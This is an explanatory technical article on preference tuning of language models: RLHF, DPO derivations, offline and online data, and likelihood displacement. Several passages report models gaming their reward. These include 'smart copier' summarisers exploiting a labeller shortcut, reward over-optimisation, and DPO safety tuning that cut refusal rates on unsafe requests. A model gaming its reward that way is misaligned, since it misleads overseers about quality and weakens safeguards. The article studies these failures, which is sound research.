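# Exploration, credit assignment and offline learning in preference tuning of language models

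## Preference tuning as a reinforcement learning problem

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. People compare the model's responses, and training then makes the kind they prefer more likely. By this stage, the model has learned to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a large body of text, and usually also to imitate a smaller set of demonstrations written by people. This earlier training makes the model fluent but does little to teach it which of two fluent answers a reader would prefer. The best-known form of preference tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses methods from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that uses rewards to improve a system's actions.

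Preference tuning was used on simulated robots and Atari games before it was applied to language models. Its most influential early demonstration in language was InstructGPT, a tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its three training steps, which used data from 40 hired contractors. GPT-3 was first trained to imitate the contractors' demonstrations. A second model was then trained on the contractors' rankings of responses to predict which response they would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the first model to produce responses that the second scored highly. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

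In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible response, or each possible next token, a probability. The model before preference tuning is the *reference model*. Preference tuning fits textbook reinforcement learning only loosely, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes several differences. A model trained on human judgements has to estimate the reward, which in a game is set by the rules. The response to one prompt does not affect which prompt comes next, whereas a move in a game changes the player's next position. The reward also usually applies to a whole response rather than to the steps within it. Much of the difficulty of preference tuning comes from having to estimate the reward and from getting only one per response.

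### How people compare responses

Preference tuning asks people to compare answers rather than give each one a mark out of ten. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried absolute scores in early experiments and found that people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently. Their tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Judging answers is also easier than writing them, and people can often recognise a good answer that they could not produce.

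Teams collect preference data in several formats. Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four responses and asked for the best, so that reading one prompt yielded more than one comparison. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Another common design shows two responses and a scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with or without a tie in the middle. Lambert notes that trainers often discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response won. Chat products collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. Teams can also create some comparisons without a judge. For example, they can ask a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", ask again without that condition, and mark the first poem as the winner.

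Human comparisons are expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with comparisons arriving in weekly batches. Many teams therefore use another language model as the judge.

Preference labels are also noisy. On four-way choices in two of their tasks, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They agreed with the hired labellers on 38% of the choices about sentiment and 46% of those about summaries. Some errors are systematic, as judges tend to favour long answers, flattering answers and answers with a good opening. The labels are also relative, so the winning response may be wrong if the other one was worse.

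The same experiments show how such habits reach the model. The labellers' instructions for summaries penalised inaccuracy but not copying. The tuned models became what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble. Labellers significantly preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some labellers may have used it as a quick test of accuracy.

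### From comparisons to a reward

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A real model could produce far more, but three are enough for the arithmetic. Response A is bland and evasive, B is decent, and C is excellent. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Their true rewards, which nobody observes directly, are 0, 1 and 2.

The usual bridge from rewards to judgements is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

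$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the responses, $r$ is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Under this assumption, B beats A and C beats B in about 73% of comparisons, because the rewards in each pair differ by 1, and C beats A in about 88%.

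Fitting reverses the direction. The trainer has a pile of judgements and wants the rewards that would make them most probable, a procedure that *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes out as maximum likelihood. In practice this means minimising, over all the recorded pairs, the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

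If A and B start with equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, and the loss is 0.69 per comparison. Suppose judges chose B in 73 out of 100 comparisons. The average loss is then lowest when B's score is about 1 higher than A's. The share of comparisons in which judges chose A determines the size of this gap. If they had chosen B all 100 times, widening the gap would always lower the loss further.

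The *reward model* that produces these scores is normally a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. It is used because it can score responses that no judge has seen. Only the differences between scores affect the predicted judgements, so rewards of 10, 11 and 12 would predict the same judgements as 0, 1 and 2. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's responses.

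The Bradley-Terry assumption restricts which preferences can be represented. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a special case of a general preference model, which allows any probability that A is preferred to B, provided that this and the probability that B is preferred to A add up to 1. If judges mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can represent those preferences, but the general model can. A pool of judges with different tastes can produce such a cycle even when each judge is consistent. Most preference tuning accepts the restriction in order to have a single score to maximize.

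### Raising the reward without straying too far

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step would be to train the policy until its responses score as high as possible. That goes badly. The reward model learned from a limited range of responses, and outside that range its scores mean little. Continued training can then raise the learned reward while true quality falls, a failure called *over-optimisation*. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference model:

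$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses y drawn from the policy π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty, so a small β lets the policy move far from π_ref.

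Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable, and it preserves some variety in the responses. In their style experiments, the penalty was also part of the task, because the labellers judged only whether a continuation was, for example, cheerful, and the penalty had to keep it coherent and on topic.

This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of the course that accompanies the book, derives line by line. Write the KL term as an average, so that the whole objective becomes the average of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Divide by −β, which turns the maximum into a minimum, and fold the reward into the logarithm. What remains to be minimised is the average of

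$$\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log w(y), \qquad \text{where } w(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The weights w(y) are almost a probability distribution, except that they do not sum to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), repairs that and adds only a constant that the policy cannot affect. The average is now a KL divergence between the policy and the rescaled weights. A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when its two distributions are identical. So the best policy is

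$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{w(y)}{Z(x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the products so that they sum to 1. For the three responses at β = 1, the products are 0.90 × 1 = 0.90, 0.09 × 2.72 = 0.245 and 0.01 × 7.39 = 0.074. Dividing each by their sum, 1.22, gives the middle row of the table. At β = 0.25, the multipliers for B and C rise to 55 and 2,981.

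| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Optimal at β = 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Optimal at β = 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 3.67 |

At β = 1 the optimal policy still gives A, the worst answer, three times out of four. The penalty for moving further from the reference policy would outweigh the gain in reward, so this behavior does not indicate a training failure. Even at β = 0.25 the optimal policy does not always give C. Always giving C would yield a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.15, for a net of 0.85, while the optimal policy has a reward of 1.81 and a penalty of 0.92, for a net of 0.89.

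Wu and colleagues infer from the formula that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability the optimal policy gives any response is within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference model's. (They write η for 1/β, as some other papers do.) The optimal policy therefore gives nonzero probability to exactly the same responses as the reference model.

The optimal policy cannot be computed directly from the formula, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and, in the style experiments, continuations of 24 tokens, which makes more than 10^112 candidates for each prompt, too many to sum. Training therefore has to approach the optimum another way. One method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and the older method is to sample responses.

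### Policy gradients

*Policy-gradient* methods sample responses from the policy, score them, and adjust the policy's parameters to make responses with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. REINFORCE, the simplest such method, moves the parameters along the gradient of the sampled response's log-probability, scaled by the response's reward minus a baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which both OpenAI teams used, makes several updates from each batch of responses and limits how far any one batch can shift the policy. It usually uses a second network, a critic, to estimate the baseline. In both methods, the score is the reward minus β times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, so the KL penalty is subtracted from each response's reward.

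In the three-response example, learning by sampling initially favours the decent answer, B, over the excellent one, C. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so the penalty is zero and the average reward is 0.11. C's reward is 1.89 above that average and B's is 0.89 above it, but the policy produces C only 1% of the time and B 9% of the time. If each response has its own adjustable score, the expected update to that score is the response's probability times its advantage, which is about 0.08 for B and 0.02 for C. The first updates therefore raise B's score about four times as much as C's.

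### One action or many

There are two ways to frame preference tuning as a decision problem. In the first, the prompt is a given context, the whole response is a single action, and one reward follows. Reinforcement learning calls this a *contextual bandit*. In the second, each token is an action. The *state* is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action only appends the chosen token. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) formally defines this token-level problem as a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions in reinforcement learning.

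The two descriptions assign a response the same probability, since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The KL penalty likewise splits into a sum of one log-ratio per token. Small changes in token probabilities can therefore produce a large change in the probability of a whole response. At β = 0.25, the optimal policy makes C about 84 times as likely as before. If C is 20 tokens long, the probability of each token has to rise by only about 25% on average.

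The bandit and token-level formulations differ in how they let a trainer specify the reward. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues for the bandit formulation because the reward arrives only at the end-of-response token, and earlier tokens receive only their share of the KL penalty. Appending a token is also deterministic, so the paper argues that modeling the intermediate states adds complexity but no information. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise identifies the absence of unknown dynamics to explore as the main appeal of the bandit view, but notes that a single reward for the whole response is sparse feedback.

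*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues instead for a token-level formulation. A policy that maps a prompt to a distribution over sentences leaves out that language models write one token at a time, and a reward defined on tokens can carry more information than one defined on sentences. If a 200-token answer is sound except for a wrong date at token 40, a bandit method raises or lowers the probability of all 200 tokens together. The token-level formulation makes it possible to attribute the error to the date.

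If the reward depends only on the finished response, the bandit and token-level framings have the same best policy, and the disagreement is about which one makes that policy easier to learn. Practitioners mix the two framings. For example, Ouyang and colleagues describe their set-up as a bandit environment but apply the KL penalty at each token.

### Three practical questions

Someone tuning a language model on preferences faces three reinforcement learning problems: deciding what can be learned from the comparisons already collected (offline learning), which responses to have judged next (exploration), and which parts of a response to reinforce after it has been judged (credit assignment).

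The small example contains all of them. Suppose a team draws 1,000 pairs of responses from the reference model. About 810 pairs will compare A with itself and give no information about the rewards. About 162 will compare A with B, about 18 A with C, and perhaps two B with C. Yet the optimal policy at β = 0.25 gives C 84% of the time. The data have poor *coverage*, meaning that they contain few of the responses a good policy would give. With only 100 pairs, there is a 13% chance that C does not appear at all, and any fitting method could then estimate C's reward only by generalising from comparisons of A with B. Coverage also depends on how far tuning is meant to move the policy from the reference model. At β = 1 the optimal policy gives C only 6% of the time, and the same data cover its responses much better.

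A team that can still pay for judgements might deliberately search for a new response, C, to compare with an existing response, B. It could also rely on the ordinary randomness of sampling to produce C, which *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls passive exploration. If a judge prefers C to B, that judgement provides only one bit of information. When the two responses differ in one well-placed caveat and a dozen irrelevant phrases, the trainer cannot tell from that bit which difference led to the preference.

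Writers often confuse the distinction between offline and online tuning with the one between on-policy and off-policy responses. *Offline* tuning uses judgements collected beforehand, while *online* tuning collects new judgements of the model's responses during training. *On-policy* responses come from the current model, while *off-policy* responses come from another model or an earlier version. All four combinations of tuning and response type occur.

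- Offline and on-policy: a team samples pairs from its model, has them all judged, and then begins tuning that same model on them. Strictly, the pairs are on-policy only for the first update, after which the model has moved. Lambert observes that people who work with preference data use the word more softly, for responses from the current family of models.
- Offline and off-policy: the team tunes on a ready-made set of judged responses that other models wrote. Lambert's example is the synthetic preference data for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.
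- Online and on-policy: the current model writes two responses, a judge picks one at once, and the model updates on that pair before writing the next.
- Online and off-policy: to save time, some machines generate responses for judging while others update the model, so each response comes from a version slightly out of date by the time it is used. Lambert calls such training asynchronous.

Classical RLHF with a reward model is hard to place in this scheme. The policy generates new responses throughout training and the reward model scores them, but the human comparisons used to train the reward model may all predate the policy's training. Xie and colleagues class it as offline for that reason, while others call it online because the responses are new. InstructGPT falls between the two because most of its human comparisons were of responses from models fine-tuned only to imitate demonstrations,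 but some were of responses from models already tuned with PPO.

Collecting new human comparisons as the policy changes can make a large difference on one task and little or none on another. Ziegler and colleagues ran their summarisation experiment offline, with all comparisons drawn from the original model's outputs, and online, with new comparisons collected during training. On a set of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the online policy's summaries 71% of the time, and the offline policy's were often inaccurate. On the style tasks, with 5,000 comparisons each, labellers split almost evenly between the online and offline policies.

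## Learning from a fixed set of judged responses

A team that already has a set of comparisons can tune a model on them without generating new responses. The usual method is DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It replaces the reward model and sampling loop of classical RLHF with a single loss that takes a few lines of code. Lambert recalls that it took practitioners until about the autumn of 2023 to find data and settings that worked. Open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made the method popular.

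### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and divides the product by Z(x). Used forwards, the formula turns a reward into a policy. DPO uses it backwards. Taking the logarithm of both sides and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

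The first term needs only the probabilities that two models give to one response, which are cheap to compute. The second contains Z(x), which is far too large a sum to compute. But it is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the second term cancels:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right)$$

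The best policy π\* is still unknown. DPO puts the model in training, π_θ, in its place and looks for the parameters that make the recorded judgements most probable, just as one would fit a reward model. For one pair the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}\right)$$

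The quantity β log(π_θ/π_ref) is the model's *implicit reward* for a response. In the running example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the optimal policy at β = 0.25 gives them implicit rewards of −0.89, 0.11 and 1.11. Each is below the true reward by the same constant, β log Z(x) = 0.89. The differences between the implicit rewards therefore match the differences between the true rewards, and comparisons provide information only about these differences.

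Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is scaled by a weight that is larger the more the implicit rewards favor the rejected response. At the start, both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is 0.5. It falls to 0.12 if the chosen response's implicit reward is higher by 2, and rises to 0.88 if the rejected response's is higher by 2. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO, which includes the weighting, controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or beat it on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

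Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, describe offline reinforcement learning as learning from data collected in advance, without online interaction. DPO fits that description because the model generates no responses during training and only computes the probabilities of recorded ones. The loss has the form of ordinary classification, but the result is a policy. Held-out comparisons can therefore show that the model ranks recorded responses well, but not that it generates good ones. A classifier is used on examples like the held-out ones, while a tuned model generates its own responses, which resemble the recorded ones less the further tuning has moved the model.

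### What the comparisons leave open

Suppose the team in the running example draws 50 pairs from the reference model, which gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The chance that none of the 100 responses is C is 0.99^100, or about 37%. About eight of the pairs will compare A with B. If the judgements correctly put B's reward 1 above A's, the DPO loss at β = 0.25 is lowest when the policy gives B about 5.5 times as often as A.

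That condition does not constrain the probability of C. Probabilities of 0.15, 0.84 and 0.01 for A, B and C satisfy it, as do 0.08, 0.42 and 0.50, or 0.015, 0.085 and 0.90. All three policies have the same loss. Because C is the excellent response, the last policy would be good, but only by luck, since the loss would be just as low if C were gibberish.

The original objective does distinguish between these policies, because its KL penalty would be about 0.40 for the first and 1.0 for the last. DPO uses the reference model only through its probabilities for recorded responses, so it does not penalize moving probability onto C. Classical RLHF would have no more information about C's true reward, but its policy would sometimes generate C during training, and the reward model would then score it and the KL penalty would apply.

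*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which infinitely many policies minimise the loss while giving probability to responses outside the data. Its smallest example has three possible responses and two contradictory judgements, one preferring the first response to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. Splitting the probability equally between the first two responses minimises the DPO loss, but so does putting all of it on the third, which neither judgement covers.

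Which of these solutions training reaches depends on the model. If every response had its own adjustable score, DPO would raise B's score, lower A's and leave C's unchanged, and C's probability would rise only from 1% to about 1.3%. But a language model's responses all share the same parameters, so a step that separates A from B also moves C. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this in a small decision tree with three choices at each step and a single recorded preference between two paths. They first trained a small recurrent network to imitate the preferred path, then applied DPO and two related losses. All three losses made both recorded paths less likely and moved substantial probability onto paths that were not in the data.

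### Chosen responses that lose probability

Since the loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, training can lower it while both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. Earlier explanations cited limited model capacity, responses with many tokens and the interaction of many training examples. Razin and colleagues therefore trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models to give the preferred token, ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this ten times. The table gives the preferred token's average probability before DPO and at its lowest point.

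| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

In the first row, a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" ended up favouring "Yes". But the displacement in the third row is harmless, because the probability moved to another spelling of the same answer.

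A simplified model shows how this can happen. Language models score each possible next token by multiplying a vector for the token with a vector for the context. Suppose these vectors had a single dimension, the degree of negation, with "Never" at 2, "No" at 1 and "Yes" at −1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the context vector in the direction of their difference, 1 − 2 = −1, towards less negation. Let the starting probabilities be 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes". After the context vector has moved two units, they are 0.13, 0.001 and 0.86. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" is now the most likely token. Real models have thousands of dimensions, and training also changes the token vectors, but Razin and colleagues identify the same cause in their analysis. When two responses are alike, subtracting one from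 the other removes what they share, and the remaining difference may point towards something unrelated or opposite.

For longer responses, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score uses the model's internal vectors to measure how similar the chosen and rejected responses are. It adds up the context vectors along each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum. When models were trained on sets of 512 pairs at five levels of the score, the chosen responses lost more probability at higher scores and gained probability at low scores. The number of edits separating the two responses, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the loss.

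In the most worrying result, safety training made models refuse unsafe requests less often. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two responses to each request, and marked refusals as preferred. When both responses were refusals, as they were for more than 70% of the requests, a reward model chose between them. DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. This happened even though the responses came from the models being tuned.

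Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Adding a loss term that rewards imitating the chosen response also prevented the fall, though it raised refusal rates less. An easy precaution for a team building such a dataset is to avoid pairs in which both responses are nearly equivalent refusals.

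A chosen response can lose probability without the model getting worse. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy in the running example gives B only 0.04% of the time, down from 9% under the reference model, even though judges prefer B to A, because C gets nearly all the probability. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues add that teams often build the reference model by imitating the chosen responses, and almost any movement away from such a model makes those responses less likely on average. In their experiments, summaries improved at first as the chosen responses lost probability, and got worse only beyond a certain point. Razin and colleagues also suspect that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has worked well. Whether it does harm depends on which responses gain the probability, and because neither the loss nor the chosen response's probability shows this, someone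 has to sample from the model and read the responses.

### Training past the best point

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether DPO over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model whose errors a policy could exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC. IPO (identity preference optimisation) penalises the squared distance between the log-ratio gap and a fixed target. SLiC's loss drops to zero once the gap reaches a set size. They used GPT-4 to judge each model's summaries against those in the dataset.

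For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Runs with a small β often peaked after a quarter of the data and got worse over the rest of a single pass. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost at once. IPO stayed closer to the reference model and its win rate fell less, with little or no decline at the largest model size.

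One explanation for DPO's decline is that its loss has no finite target. Datasets often contain a single judgement of each pair, and the logistic loss then keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens. IPO's greater stability fits this explanation, since its loss has a finite target. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because SLiC's loss also stops favouring a wider gap once the gap is large enough, and SLiC performed much like DPO.

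The win rates followed a formula from earlier work on reward models, $d(a - b\log d)$, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. A plain quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence supports a rise and then a fall in win rate as d grows more strongly than it supports this particular formula.

The researchers also found that neither the training loss nor the share of comparisons that the implicit reward ranked correctly was a good guide to which checkpoints wrote better summaries. These measures had little or no correlation with summary quality for DPO and SLiC. The correlation for IPO was weak and came entirely from larger models doing better on both counts. A team using DPO therefore cannot use its training curves to decide when to stop, and has to save checkpoints, sample from them and have the samples judged. Penalising length did not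 solve the problem either. The main experiments cover one summarisation task and models that are small by present standards, although the researchers saw similar trends on a dialogue dataset and with a Gemma model.

### Explanations and repairs since 2025

Later work has mostly tried to identify which part of DPO lets probability shift to responses outside the data. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) attributes the problem to the regularisation. In the original objective, the KL penalty averages over responses that the current model writes. In an offline method, it averages over responses from another model, so it constrains the policy on the wrong responses. The paper proposes weighting each recorded response by how much more likely the current model is to write it than the model that produced it. This should help where the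 data contain few relevant responses, but it cannot help where they contain none, because only recorded responses can be reweighted.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces displacement to the lack of normalisation of the implicit reward. It adds a term that conserves the total probability of the chosen and rejected responses, so the chosen response should gain whatever probability the rejected one loses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty instead, and derives a condition that a divergence must meet for the resulting loss to resist displacement. SquaredPO, a loss built on this result, performed competitively with DPO and was more robust to over-optimisation.

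Training on a pair can also change the probability of responses outside it. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one DPO step on a single pair raised the probability of paraphrases of the chosen response but barely changed that of unrelated responses. The paper calls this "semantic spillover" and suggests it as a possible cause of displacement. Spillover can also be useful, since without it a comparison of A and B could not teach the model anything about C. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues against discarding near-identical pairs. Its method tries small changes to the parameters and uses the pair to identify those that make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

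*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) shows that DPO can go wrong on responses absent from its training data. It compared DPO with GRPO, an online policy-gradient method that scores several responses to each prompt against one another. The model had to answer in a strict format that a program could check. With a small β, DPO's answers broke the format. GRPO's answers always kept to it, even without a KL penalty, because any malformed answer during training immediately earned a reward of −1. The task was narrow, and human judges would not give as clear a signal as the automatic check.

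Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, question whether the data are the main limit. They compared ordinary DPO with an iterative version that repeatedly generates and labels new responses. Both started from the same comparisons, with a strong reward model standing in for human judges. The iterative version performed better, even though its labels came from a preference model fitted to those same comparisons and so contained no new information about the judges. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to that preference model, which started from the same checkpoint as the policy but had a separate output for the reward. It judged newly generated responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did.

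DP3O, an offline method, first fits an explicit preference model, then trains the policy on a blend of that model's estimated probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the first response wins, and the recorded yes-or-no labels. It performed about as well as the repeated version and took about 42% less training time. So part of what looks like a shortage of data is a weakness in how DPO uses the data it has. The experiments isolating this effect used models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

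Adding an imitation term to the DPO loss is the simplest repair and may be enough for many purposes. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used this combined loss and found that the decline in the probability of chosen responses largely disappeared, although it did not test the same set-up without the term. It also cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after a correction for multiple testing. This is a good reason to be wary when a single paper reports an improved loss.

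### Methods that do not need pairs

The repairs above all build on DPO or a close relative, so they need pairs of responses. Much of the feedback that a deployed system collects rates a single response instead, such as a thumbs-up or a classifier's score. Three offline methods can use this feedback. Each estimates how good a response is compared with what is expected for that prompt. In paired data, the second response provides this baseline.

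Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, work at the level of tokens. Their method, ILQL, learns two functions from logged text. Q(h, a) estimates the total future reward after adding token a to the history h, and V(h) estimates the value of the history itself. Training moves Q(h, a) towards the immediate reward plus the (discounted) value of the next history. It fits V to Q by minimising a lopsided squared error:

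$$|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(h,a) - V(h)$$

At τ = 0.5, V is the average over the logged continuations. At τ = 0.9, the loss weights underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates, so if half the continuations are worth 0 and half are worth 1, V settles at 0.9 instead of 0.5. A higher τ therefore moves V closer to the value of the best logged continuation, without using any unlogged ones. A further term lowers Q for tokens absent from the data, which is a form of pessimism. To generate text, ILQL takes a model that imitates the logs and multiplies each token's probability by exp(k(Q − V)), where k has the same role as 1/β.

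ILQL is designed to find good responses even when they begin in ways that usually lead to bad ones. Snell and colleagues imagine a set of film reviews in which positive texts usually begin "The movie was" and negative ones "The movie wasn't", but the best reviews also begin "The movie wasn't". A method that scores openings by their average outcome will avoid "The movie wasn't", while ILQL can learn that this opening can lead to the best reviews.

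The ILQL experiments used GPT-2 small, mainly on a game in which the model asks questions to identify an image. With the ordinary reward, ILQL scored −5.21, and imitation of the best logged games did slightly better at −5.07. With a penalty for questions that drew a yes or a no, ILQL scored −5.57 and imitation scored −7.48. The logged players had asked many such questions, so imitation had few good games to copy. On Reddit comments, ILQL eliminated replies that a toxicity filter flagged. A simpler method that learns average outcomes did the same, so this result does not show a need for multi-step planning. ILQL took about twice as long to train as supervised learning and needed three networks for training and two for generation. Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, left ILQL out of their comparisons because it requires changes to the model's architecture.

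Their own method, A-LoL, is much closer to ordinary fine-tuning. It treats the whole response as one action and computes its *advantage*, the reward minus the average reward that the reference model would earn on the same prompt. A small network on top of the frozen reference model estimates that average. The update direction is

$$\big(R(x,y) - V_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

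with limits on the middle factor, and A-LoL discards every response whose advantage is negative. In the running example the reference model's average reward is 0.11, so the method would drop A and imitate B with weight 0.89 and C with weight 1.89. Since every update raises the probability of a logged response, the push against a similar rejected response, which causes displacement in DPO, is absent. The price is that the model learns nothing from bad responses except to ignore them.

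Baheti and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 143,000 conversations from a dataset on helpful and harmless assistance. A-LoL dropped about a third of the preferred responses. A separate reward model scored the A-LoL variants that use a reference model at 57.3 to 57.9, compared with 58.6 for DPO and 51.9 for plain imitation. DPO's responses were about 50% longer and less varied. Human judges tended to prefer A-LoL, but the safety comparisons used fewer than 50 conversations per method. The rewards came from a classifier trained on human comparisons, so only the method's second stage avoided pairs. A-LoL's strength is clearer in a test on Reddit replies, where the best variants trained only on downvoted replies scored 3.18 on a sum of five automatic measures, close to the 3.28 of the best variant trained on upvoted replies.

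Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, return to the equation behind DPO. DPO removes the term β log Z(x) by subtracting one response's reward from another's. Their method, direct reward optimisation (DRO), has only one response to work with, so it learns the term instead, as a function V(x) with its own network. The loss is a squared error:

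$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2$$

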